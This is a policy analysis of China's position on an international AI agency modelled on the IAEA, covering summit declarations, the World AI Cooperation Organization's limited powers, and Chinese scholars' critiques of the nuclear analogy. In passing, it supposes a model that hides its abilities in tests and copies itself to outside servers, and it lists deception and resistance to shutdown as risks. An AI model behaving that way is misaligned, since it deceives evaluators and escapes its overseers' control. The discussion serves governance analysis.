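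China joined the declaration at the Bletchley summit even though only 28 countries and the EU took part, which suggests that it does not object on principle to rules made in small groups. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes "unintended issues of control" and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It covers safety in much more detail than the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted at China's initiative eight months later. But it requires little of the countries that joined, and each could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

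In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when an AI system poses a "severe risk", for instance by evading human oversight, and to develop testing guidelines together. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China then supported the Paris declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, as DW (2025) reported, and endorsed the one in New Delhi. Few Chinese went to New Delhi. One likely reason is that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, as *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* noted.

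China's record at the military AI summits only partly fits a pattern of signing general principles and holding back when a text gets closer to a commitment. China endorsed the opening call to action at The Hague, then stayed out in Seoul, where the text said that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). The A Coruña text left out the nuclear point, but China still declined to endorse it, as did the United States, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research school. Only 40 of the 85 states present had endorsed it when RSIS counted. Some delegates blamed strains between Washington and its European allies (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*), but those strains do little to explain China's choice.

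In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained. Although the UN is China's preferred forum, the subject of the resolution seems to have mattered more to China than the venue.

China's preference for the UN also sounds weaker on military matters. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting on military AI that weapon systems should stay under human control at all times, but he asked only that the UN play an "appropriate role", according to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

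None of this strictly contradicts the official position, because China can treat the UN as the main channel and still use others. But that flexibility makes the position of little use for predicting which agreements China will sign.

### Inspectors, speed and the veto

An IAEA-style agency needs inspectors, and the UN has none for AI. It has an independent scientific panel, which published its first preliminary report in 2026, and the Global Dialogue, a forum for governments. Sun called for "universally accepted international rules and coordination mechanisms". In September 2026, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Both were describing more than the UN now does, but neither mentioned checking compliance. Guterres went a little further in Shanghai and asked governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management, according to UN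 News' *Guterres*.

China's allies on this subject may not press for inspectors either. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, said the Geneva dialogue would be measured by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. An AI agency designed by the Group, whose members are a majority in the UN, might well resemble the IAEA's work promoting nuclear technology more than its inspections.

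Consensus at the UN is also slow. Three years passed between Guterres's request for a new UN entity and the first Global Dialogue, which is only a meeting. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members still disagreed in September 2025 over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks. Ma spoke that week of "gradually" building a framework, but by the following July Xi wanted one soon.

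The Chinese reply would be that faster rules from a small group produce the split standards Fu warned about. That is a fair point about ordinary AI products, which cross borders and have to work together, but it is weaker for the handful of models that might escape control, since very few countries can build them. A limit agreed by the United States and China would cover most of the danger, and the rest of the UN could join later. Fu's remarks suggest that he is in no great hurry. Asked about regulation in July 2026, he said that too much would "stifle innovation", though he also warned against giving companies free rein.

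The Security Council veto is the hardest problem for an agency with enforcement powers. If inspectors reported a dangerous training run in China or the United States and the case went to the Council, the accused government could block any penalty. No organisation can force either country to shut down a data centre, but members of an agency outside the UN could act together, for example by cutting off chip supplies, without first asking the Council. Inspectors' findings would still have some value after a veto, since other governments would know what had happened and could respond on their own.

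Chinese officials do not appear to have answered this objection publicly. The ministry's account of Ma's speech to the Council does not cover what the Council should do when a permanent member is the offender.

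## Is the World AI Cooperation Organization China's answer to an AI IAEA?

So far, WAICO looks much more like the part of the IAEA that trains scientists and spreads nuclear technology than the part that sends inspectors. Nothing its founders have announced suggests that it could act against anyone. If it did have the power to act against a dangerous AI project, it would not have to ask the Security Council first, because it is outside the UN.

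### From proposal to signing

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* that he called on countries to coordinate on AI's development and security. Two years earlier, China's Global AI Governance Initiative had backed UN talks on an institution, and China was now offering to host one. Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that included exporting American AI to allies, so it was easy to see the two as competing bids.

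China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's speech. Most of its thirteen points are about development, including infrastructure, data, energy and open-source software. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats. The plan keeps the UN as the main channel and supports its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It does not give any international body the job of testing models.

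Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the new organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported an international consortium to deal with emerging AI risks. Li and Ma proposed something broader, which a government could join without taking any view on those risks.

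For nearly a year no government publicly declared itself a member. Xi promoted the proposed organization at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea on 1 November 2025. On 17 June 2026, officials presenting a white paper on global governance announced that China was stepping up preparations for it, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm, described the project as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

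A month later, on 16 July, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Guterres attended. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). However, the UN itself has not joined, and in 2023 Guterres had asked for a UN entity with monitoring mechanisms.

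Eight more states signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July. The next day Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed in front of Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and Georgia and Tanzania signed separately, according to China Central Television. The total had reached 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

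Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the same figure on 9 November while explaining China's ratification, and called all 38 "founding members". Nine of them had signed after the ceremony, so countries could evidently still become founding members for some weeks afterwards. Either no country joined between August and November, or Guo's figure leaves out those that joined later.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Guo said China was the first state to ratify. A commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* emphasized that China had acted in under four months and argued that AI governance could not wait. On 18 November the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti reported that Russia's government had also accepted the agreement.

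WAICO may still exist mostly on paper. Three days after the signing, Xinhua said the agreement laid the legal basis for the organisation's formal establishment, which implies that this had not yet happened. In November Guo was still talking about getting it up and running.

### What the agreement contains

The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public. China's legislature normally prints the treaties it ratifies in its gazette, so a Chinese text may follow. For now, outsiders rely on summaries by the Foreign Ministry and state media, which explain WAICO's purposes fairly well but include almost nothing about how it will make decisions.

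According to the Foreign Ministry's summary, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional group of communications authorities, lists WAICO's objectives as wider cooperation, more access to AI technology and services, and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. Safety is therefore one of the official purposes, but promoting it could mean only holding seminars, and neither summary mentions a duty on members to test models or report accidents.

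Xinhua reported that the agreement covers WAICO's functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership, without explaining what it provides on any of them. Several questions remain open:

- **Organs.** WAICO presumably has some equivalent of the IAEA's Board and Director General, but its founders have not named a head or described a council.
- **Voting.** Xinhua wrote that members will follow the principles of sovereign equality and consultation. That could mean one vote each, or it could mean consensus, which would let any member block a decision. China has also accepted weighted voting elsewhere. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in Beijing, it holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions.
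- **Funding.** IAEA members pay compulsory shares of the regular budget, which covers most inspection work, while technical aid depends largely on voluntary contributions. China has not announced who will pay for WAICO. If China pays for most of it, it will have a large say in the programme whatever the voting rules.
- **Entry into force.** The IAEA's Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so the agency could not begin without leading nuclear states. WAICO's threshold is not public.
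- **Membership.** Ma's promise to admit any willing government leaves out who approves a new member, whether members can suspend one another, and whether a candidate has to be a state, which matters for Taiwan.

The way Russia joined WAICO is indirect evidence of the organisation's powers. A 1995 Russian law requires parliament to ratify any agreement to join an international organisation whose decisions would bind Russia. The government instead accepted the WAICO agreement by a decree signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, so its lawyers presumably concluded that WAICO's decisions would not bind Russia. This evidence is better than anything in the official summaries, and it is consistent with Russia's position in the Security Council in 2023, when it opposed supranational AI bodies.

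The decree also instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. The United States has the same clerical role for the IAEA's Statute.

Xinhua's report of 19 July comes closest to a direct statement on binding rules. It describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation and says that joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That wording allows for necessary constraints, but it reads like reassurance to governments that worried about joining a regulator.

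### How it compares with the IAEA

| Function | IAEA | WAICO, as its founders describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and technical aid | Trains scientists, supports research, brokers supplies of fuel and equipment | Training, joint research, technical cooperation, matching supply with demand |
| Standards | Writes safety standards, which bind its own operations and the projects it assists | Guidelines promised in 2025; by 2026, shared policy and best practice |
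| Inspection | Checks records and visits sites | None announced |
| Reporting to the Security Council | Board reports breaches to the Council and the General Assembly | None announced; cooperation with the UN still under discussion |
| Response to violations | Can cut off help, ask for material back and suspend privileges | None announced |

WAICO most resembles the IAEA in its role of promoting technology. Xinhua's report lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity-building, to make AI more accessible and ensure that developing countries benefit equally. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage joint open-source projects. The third is to support the UN's role, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

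The matching platform roughly corresponds to the IAEA's brokering of nuclear fuel and equipment. But the IAEA's help with a project comes with safeguards, so a government that wants a reactor has to accept inspections. WAICO could set a similar condition, requiring countries that get access to a large computing cluster through it to declare what they train there and let somebody check. Nobody has proposed this, and the emphasis on open-source models works against it, because a supplier can't withhold a model after publishing its weights.

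WAICO's plans for standards seem to have become less ambitious. In July 2025 Ma said that its first job would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines. A year later guidelines were not among the three priorities, although the second includes building consensus on policy and sharing best practice. The change may only reflect what Xinhua chose to emphasise, or it could reflect what prospective members had asked for in the meantime. WAICO could still write voluntary standards for AI testing, much as the IAEA does for nuclear safety, and would not need inspectors to do so.

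A supporter could argue that WAICO might develop an inspection system over time, as the IAEA did. The IAEA adopted its first general safeguards rules in 1961, four years after it began work, and the far wider system that covers all of a state's nuclear material came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the IAEA's Statute included the right to inspect from the beginning, and both superpowers were members. Unless WAICO's unpublished text contains a similar right, inspections would need an amendment or a separate treaty, and the United States would still be outside.

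### If a member trained a dangerous model

Suppose a company in a member state is training a new model, and its staff find that the model hides its abilities in tests and tries to copy itself to outside servers. The member state would most likely be China, since none of the other known members has companies near the frontier of AI development.

Under an IAEA-style agency, the company would have declared the training run in advance. Inspectors could compare its declaration with the computing logs, talk to the staff and test the model themselves. A breach could go to the Security Council, where China could veto any penalty, but by then every member would know what the inspectors had found.

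WAICO has not announced any way to discover the problem itself, so it would have to hear about it from the company, the Chinese government or the press. It could then call a meeting, ask China for an explanation, circulate advice on how to contain such a model and help other members test their own systems for the same behaviour. This could be useful, particularly if the model was open-source and members were already running copies. If China wanted to cooperate, it could use WAICO to warn 37 other governments at once.

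As its founders have described it so far, WAICO could not send inspectors into a company's data centre, demand its training records or order the company to stop. Another member state could take the matter to the Security Council, but any UN member can already do that without WAICO.

WAICO's most plausible sanction would be to cut off aid, which the IAEA can also do. That might work on a member that depends on WAICO for training or computing power, but it would not work on China, which supplies them. If the laboratory were American, WAICO would have no standing, although it could still pass on warnings.

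### Rival bloc, UN partner or development body

One argument for seeing WAICO as a rival bloc is its membership. None of the founders belongs to the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan. The founders include Russia and, according to Caixin Global's machine-written digest of the conference, Venezuela. Iran signed two weeks later. Stanciuc links WAICO's growth to American pressure on countries to choose a side, and to a doctrine of "digital sovereignty" that China had put forward at the UN in July.

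The G7's absence is more telling because Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as founding members in 2015, although Washington objected. A bank can offer contracts, which an AI forum may not, but the comparison still suggests that European governments now see more risk, or less benefit, in joining a Chinese-led institution.

On the other hand, blocs usually ask their members to withhold something from outsiders, and Xinhua reports that WAICO's members remain free to work with anyone else. The member list does not look like an alliance either. Vietnam and Brunei have claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's. Indonesia and, according to Caixin Global, Brazil are founders, and neither is a Chinese ally. Jia Guide's version of digital sovereignty, which does not require countries to take sides, would appeal to governments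 like these. WAICO increases China's influence and probably reduces America's, but membership does not commit a country to China's side.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who has led the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, argues that WAICO complements the UN. Ambassador Fu Cong has presented it the same way. The agreement invokes the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing, which he is unlikely to have done if he saw the organisation as a competitor. The work could also sensibly be divided, with the UN hosting talks among all governments while a smaller group of willing states runs training programmes.

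WAICO's plans make that division less clear. The UN already has a network for building AI capacity, which more than 20 countries including China have joined, and Guterres told the Shanghai conference that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, according to Caixin Global. WAICO's first priority is the same kind of work, so it and the UN could ask the same governments for money and experts.

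WAICO is also in tension with China's own argument for the UN. Chinese diplomats say the UN deserves to lead because it includes everyone, but WAICO has only about a fifth as many members. Its open membership is a good reply to the charge that it is one of the "small circles" Fu criticises, but it is still not universal, so by China's own standard it has a weak claim to write rules for the world. Xue's argument therefore holds up best if WAICO sticks to practical cooperation. If it began setting standards that its members then took to the UN as a group, other governments would have reason to see it as a competitor.

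From the evidence, WAICO seems to be mainly a development body. Its first two priorities concern access to AI and practical cooperation, and in November Guo again said it would focus on cooperation with the Global South. The leaders who spoke in Shanghai mostly wanted the same things. Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, and Thai Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul talked about using AI against scams and human trafficking.

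Even as a development body, WAICO would bring China influence and may bring its AI companies customers, so China's motives are not necessarily purely charitable. WAICO could also take on a safety role later. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that AI governance must cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors, and offered to host a WAICO regional office. He did not propose a chip register, at least in Caixin Global's summary, but of the leaders it covers, he came closest to calling for the control of inputs that an IAEA-style agency would need.

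## Do Chinese scholars think the nuclear comparison fits AI?

Chinese officials have apparently never said whether the IAEA would be a good model for AI. Chinese scholars have been more willing to answer. The most detailed answer comes from Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and argue that it would not. Their 2025 paper *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy") describes three differences between AI and nuclear technology and two errors that they think the comparison encourages.

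They trace the idea of an IAEA-style agency to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who wanted limits on the open release of powerful models, and to Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wanted to apply lessons from nuclear arms control to prevent an AI arms race. They say Guterres then turned Kissinger and Allison's view into a policy proposal in July 2023. But the Kissinger and Allison article they cite came out three months later, although Kissinger had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons for years. They also leave out the aviation and climate bodies that Guterres named alongside the IAEA, which makes him sound more committed to the nuclear model than he was.

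Su and Jia accept that AI and nuclear technology both have military and civilian uses, could cause disasters, and matured while two great powers were at odds. But they think many international relations scholars rely too heavily on an old theory that power goes to whichever country first masters the leading technology of its time, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles. Su and Jia prefer the view of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who stresses how widely a technology spreads through an economy. Electricity, for example, took about fifty years to raise productivity. They argue that AI and nuclear technology spread in very different ways.

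### Secret laboratories and open code

Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and had fairly few uses, while AI depends more on open-source code and on people finding uses nobody could have specified in advance. Su and Jia borrow a contrast from the American environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that nuclear technology needed a central authority because its free spread would do irreparable harm, while solar power suited loose, self-organised users. Su and Jia liken AI to solar power. They write that nuclear-style controls would slow AI's spread and widen the gap between countries that have it and countries that do not.

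This describes what happens to many models after release well, but it poorly describes how companies make the most capable ones. Another Chinese scholar, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai, provides some of the best evidence against it. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a set of essays on China, the United States and AI from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), he describes an American path that relies on a few large companies and on highly concentrated computing power and data. In his account, China puts more effort into spreading AI through the economy, with the state coordinating computing networks and opening up places to apply it. The chip industry is concentrated too. According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by American authors in AI Frontiers, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates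 production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

The concentration may not last. The same commentary, which reaches much the same conclusion as Su and Jia, cites large-scale chip smuggling and predicts that Chinese manufacturers could catch up. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, a study of US-China AI rivalry in Donald Trump's second term, write that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model for about a twentieth of what GPT-4 cost, and that developers have built more than ten thousand models on Alibaba's open Qwen series.

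Inspectors could examine a company's work while it was training a frontier model, but they would have much less to examine once it had published the weights and others could copy them. Open release is therefore a strong argument against trying to safeguard every model, but a weak one against inspecting the largest training runs before the models are released.

Nuclear technology also has wider uses than Su and Jia suggest. Reactors generate electricity and produce isotopes for treating cancer, and radiation sterilises medical equipment and helps breeders develop new crops. AI is still far more widely useful, so the contrast holds as a matter of degree. But every nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, so IAEA inspectors can track those materials without policing everything people do with nuclear science.

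Su and Jia come close to recommending similar controls for AI. They write that controls should apply to the important components and elements through which the technology spreads, not to its final forms and functions. That would keep the incentive to innovate while restraining disorderly development. This is not quite an endorsement of a chip register, because they also doubt that export controls can stop the spread of algorithms, data and computing power. But a scholar arguing in Chinese for controls on inputs could start with this passage.

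### Known dangers and unknown ones

According to Su and Jia, nuclear regulators face "information asymmetry". They know what the danger is but not where it is, because someone may be hiding it. AI regulators face "common ignorance", in which nobody can predict what the dangers will be or where they will appear. Su and Jia think this also changes how great powers behave. The nuclear powers could compete and still work together against proliferation, because both knew what they feared. Competition over AI spans many fields at once, and the competitors have not agreed on limits they will not cross.

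The clearest difference between nuclear material and AI is that AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's threshold for plutonium. The agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material should worry them.

Governments did not have that kind of knowledge when they began building the nuclear regime, though. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The IAEA began work three years later, and scientists did not warn until the early 1980s that smoke from a nuclear war might chill the planet.

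"Common ignorance" is already too strong a description of AI. In the Tsinghua essays, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, draws on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, to identify two dangers, cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. China's standards body, TC260, has listed deception and resistance to shutdown. People still don't have a good idea of how likely these things are or how capable a model has to be before they become serious. Xi and President Joe Biden also agreed on at least one minimum safeguard in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher, describes this as an important red line.

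Su and Jia conclude that people must learn to live with uncertainty. The same uncertainty could also be a reason for outsiders to test the most capable models early and often. It is, however, a reason against copying the IAEA's methods of accounting for nuclear material. AI inspectors would have to do research as well as inspect, and governments might reasonably be less willing to accept inspectors who couldn't say in advance what they were looking for.

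### One authority or many institutions

The third difference is governance. Su and Jia think concentrated nuclear dangers call for a centralised authority, while AI already has a "regime complex", a term American scholars coined in the 2000s for overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. The EU, the United States, Britain and China are each building their own rules for AI. Regulators have tried sorting systems by risk, auditing them and testing new products under supervision. Su and Jia see no good reason to expect the national differences to disappear.

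In a 2018 article, Lu Chuanying and the American researcher John Mallery applied the theory of regime complexes to the global governance of AI. This was five years before OpenAI proposed its agency, so Chinese interest in regime complexes did not begin as a response to the IAEA idea. Chinese scholars have since moved from describing such a system towards designing one. In 2024, the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making published an article by Gui Changni on how to build a regime complex for AI and another by Feng Shuai and colleagues on the rival processes already under way.

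But the nuclear order is also a regime complex. The IAEA shares the field with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the European inspectorate Euratom, a test-ban organisation and a group of nuclear suppliers that coordinates export rules. Washington and Moscow negotiated most of their arms limits directly with each other. The IAEA looks like a single authority mainly because people who compare nuclear and AI governance leave out these other arrangements.

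A regime complex can also include an inspectorate. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), writing about a regime complex for AI, expected governments mostly to adapt existing institutions but said that some functions might need entirely new ones. Su and Jia have a good objection to putting all of AI under one body, but OpenAI's plan was limited to existential risk. The fact that governance is fragmented today also doesn't prove that it should stay that way for the most dangerous systems.

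### The two errors

Su and Jia call one of the errors the "disruptive technology" error. People compare AI with nuclear technology because each stood out among the technologies of its time, but this similarity has very little to do with how either of them works. Su and Jia fear that the comparison gives AI more political importance than its technical properties justify. They also fear that it turns AI into a security matter, which pushes development into secrecy, as they see in the argument over whether companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek should release their models. Finally, they fear that it draws so much money and attention to AI that a country may miss the next important technology.

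The last point is a sensible warning for a planning ministry. Su and Jia are less convincing on how much the comparison is to blame. The United States began planning for AI in 2016, and China issued a national plan in 2017. Both governments treated AI as strategic well before Altman mentioned the IAEA to the Senate.

Su and Jia call the other mistake the Cold War error. The United States and the Soviet Union led opposing blocs that hardly traded with each other, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's economies in a world with several powers. Su and Jia argue that treating today's rivalry as a repeat of the Cold War makes every AI product and negotiation look like something one side must win, and leaves little room for other countries, companies and international bodies. They accuse American hawks of promoting the comparison to mobilise support at home for a harder line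 on China.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University partly supports them. In *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?*, an article on whether AI lets great powers escape the pattern in which a rising power and an established one drift into war, she describes a "symbiotic competition" in which linked industries, shared dangers and cross-border communities of engineers hold back a straightforward confrontation, even though AI also sharpens the contest for power. Lu and Cai Yue, a doctoral student at Tongji, are gloomier. They see little prospect of soon reversing the technological split, which centres on American chip controls, and describe a confrontation that is becoming institutional and drawing in allies. The interdependence that makes the Cold War comparison wrong was shrinking in the year Su and Jia published.

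The Cold War also offers a better precedent for cooperation than Su and Jia allow. Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and Su and Jia accept that nuclear rivalry did not remove the motive to cooperate against proliferation. They note that events such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed governments to adopt nuclear controls, and that AI has had no comparable shock. Crises did prompt much arms control, but the IAEA was founded in 1957, five years before the missile crisis.

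Su and Jia's suspicion about motives applies to Chinese writers too. If AI is like solar power, then China's open models and its offers of technology to poorer countries look like good governance, and foreign inspection of its laboratories looks like a category mistake. That doesn't make Su and Jia wrong, and nothing suggests that they were told what to write. But a reader in Washington could explain their choice of comparison the same way Su and Jia explain the hawks' choice.

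### Racing before the rules close

Su and Jia argue briefly that talk of nuclear-style rules may remind countries of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers. Governments that expect AI rules to do the same would then have a reason to push ahead with AI before the rules are written, wasting resources and feeding an arms race.

The nuclear case supports the fear of being shut out better than it supports the idea of a race to qualify before a cutoff. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state had already passed when governments signed it, so no country that learned the date from the finished text could still meet it. Latecomers' resentment also has an older precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 English-language works, reports one interpretation in which the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch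 Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, as an attempt to cement American dominance.

Whether AI rules would start a race depends on how they treat countries above the threshold. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let such countries keep their weapons, which made crossing the threshold worthwhile. Under OpenAI's plan, crossing it would bring licences and inspections, so a developer would have some reason to stay below it. But any country that expected a yearly cap on capability growth would want to advance as far as possible first, whether or not the cap was modelled on nuclear rules. Su and Jia name no government that has sped up for this reason.

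### Zheng Yongnian's hope

Zheng Yongnian, a well-known political scientist, has a different objection. He gave an interview in 2024, soon after Chinese and American officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva. In the English version, Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*, he recalls Kissinger's view that only AI could make the two countries negotiate seriously, because it threatened both. Zheng largely accepts this, and thinks AI could affect the world order more than nuclear weapons did because it is always changing and reaches into every part of life.

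He still hopes the talks do not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation". The American and Soviet talks, he says, produced only a wary "cold peace". He argues that nuclear weapons mostly serve to deter and stay far from daily life, while people use AI every day, so turning AI into a purely strategic tool would be a disaster for both countries. AI also spreads too easily for either country to shut out the other's AI. He compares a technology to a car, which needs an engine and brakes. In his view, the United States has built the engine and China the brakes, and each could learn from the other, but China now needs to work on its engine.

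Su and Jia want scholars to calm the public's fears, because anxious citizens may push their governments into more aggressive foreign policies. Zheng, by contrast, thinks a shared threat helps get the two sides to start negotiating, and worries about what kind of relationship they build after that.

Zheng does not mention that hostile negotiations produced some of the strictest inspections that great powers have ever accepted. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and each side agreed to this because it did not trust the other. Two governments sharing ideas on regulation would be on better terms, but neither would have much reason to let the other inspect anything. Zheng was talking about negotiations between two countries, so it would be a stretch to count him for or against an international agency.

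### What Chinese scholars would borrow

Chinese scholars who draw a lesson from the nuclear era mostly point to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In the Tsinghua essays, the CISS researcher Dong Ting recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis one of Nikita Khrushchev's key messages to John F. Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to decode. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. It gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react, though it did not settle their disputes. When a fabricated video sets off a diplomatic row, Dong would like China and the United States to gain the same few hours by checking with each other before they respond.

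Qi Haotian of Peking University applies the idea to military AI. In the same collection, Qi argues that any channel should have the narrow job of finding out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, confined to one place, disguised or still spreading. Each side would send a short standard message giving the time of the incident, the sector affected, its confidence about the source, any signs of deception and the steps it had taken to contain the problem. Nobody would have to settle the blame while events were still unfolding. Qi also suggests that the two countries might one day share limited information about testing and algorithm safety, which is about as close as any of these scholars comes to proposing safeguards.

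Lu and Cai doubt that the old crisis tools will work as well for military AI. Arms control and deterrence relied on each side seeing roughly what the other had. Military AI sits inside secret software and networks, so rivals assume the worst, and when a system misbehaves it is hard to establish what it did or who is responsible. Qi's plan deals with part of this by putting off the question of blame, but it does not address secrecy. A government would also still have to understand what its own system had done before it could tell anyone else. Lu and Cai still see room for the two countries to cooperate on stopping the spread of AI weapons, so they continue to use the language of nonproliferation.

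Other scholars treat the nuclear precedent as one option among several. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) identified three approaches to AI's effect on international security: learning from arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons outright, and shaping how the technology develops. They predicted that none would prevail soon. Su and Jia cite the article for the view that China and the United States could learn from superpower cooperation against proliferation, so the position they criticise has had Chinese as well as Western supporters. Qi's *超越二元论* (2025) proposed classifying relations between countries over AI by the kind of risk involved. This allows the nuclear precedent to fit some dangers and not others, which seems better than asking whether it fits AI as a whole.

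A hotline is much more limited than an IAEA-style agency because it needs only two governments and no inspectors. A non-exhaustive search of Chinese journals from 2023 to 2026 found no scholar who recommended nuclear-style safeguards or chip accounting.

### Other comparisons

Su and Jia think no single technology is an adequate analogy for AI, and suggest using several at once. They compare AI to the internet and biotechnology because it is decentralised, to electricity and the steam engine because it has general uses, and to aspartame and polyethylene because it is an ingredient in other products. For governance, they point to food safety, which has many complicated standards.

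Su and Jia choose these comparisons partly because they are less frightening. That is a reason to use them in a public information campaign, but not a good reason to think they are accurate. None of them has an obvious counterpart to an AI system that resists correction by its operators. The food safety comparison could also support inspections by foreign governments, which Su and Jia may not have intended. Governments routinely inspect food producers, and American inspectors visit plants in other countries, including China, that sell their products in the United States.

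Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan moves further from the nuclear model. In a July 2026 commentary for the magazine *Beijing Review*, he described AI as a public resource for common development and open source as an important way to share it. An agency built on that idea would try to get AI to more people and would have little reason to guard it. The same search found no Chinese scholar arguing for a body like the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or CERN, the European physics laboratory, all of which are discussed as models abroad. AI Frontiers' contributors, by contrast, recommend the aviation body and the International Telecommunication Union as models.

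Many of Su and Jia's objections to the nuclear comparison are common outside China. Two years before they wrote, Afina and Lewis (2023) of the London think tank Chatham House warned in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation. Hatz's list of common objections is also similar: AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, it is hard to detect, private companies build it, and people disagree about its risks. Su and Jia's worry about latecomers and their criticism of the Cold War framing are more distinctive.

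Hatz also offers the best reply to Su and Jia, which is that researchers often use the nuclear comparison without wanting to copy nuclear institutions. The comparison gives them terms for describing strategic problems, examples of failure to avoid, and some freedom to discuss ambitious proposals. Finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson from the comparison. By that standard Su and Jia, who want scholars to give up the analogy, have made good use of it.

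### How far these scholars represent others

No one appears to have surveyed Chinese academics about the comparison. The views described here come from fewer than twenty authors, most of whom study international relations at a handful of universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Several belong to the CISS project that has held fourteen rounds of unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. The project's members have probably spent more time with American arms-control thinking than most of their colleagues, which may help explain why the hotline appeals to them. CISS also does commissioned research for the Foreign Ministry, so its essays may carry more weight in government than ordinary journal articles, though they are not government policy.

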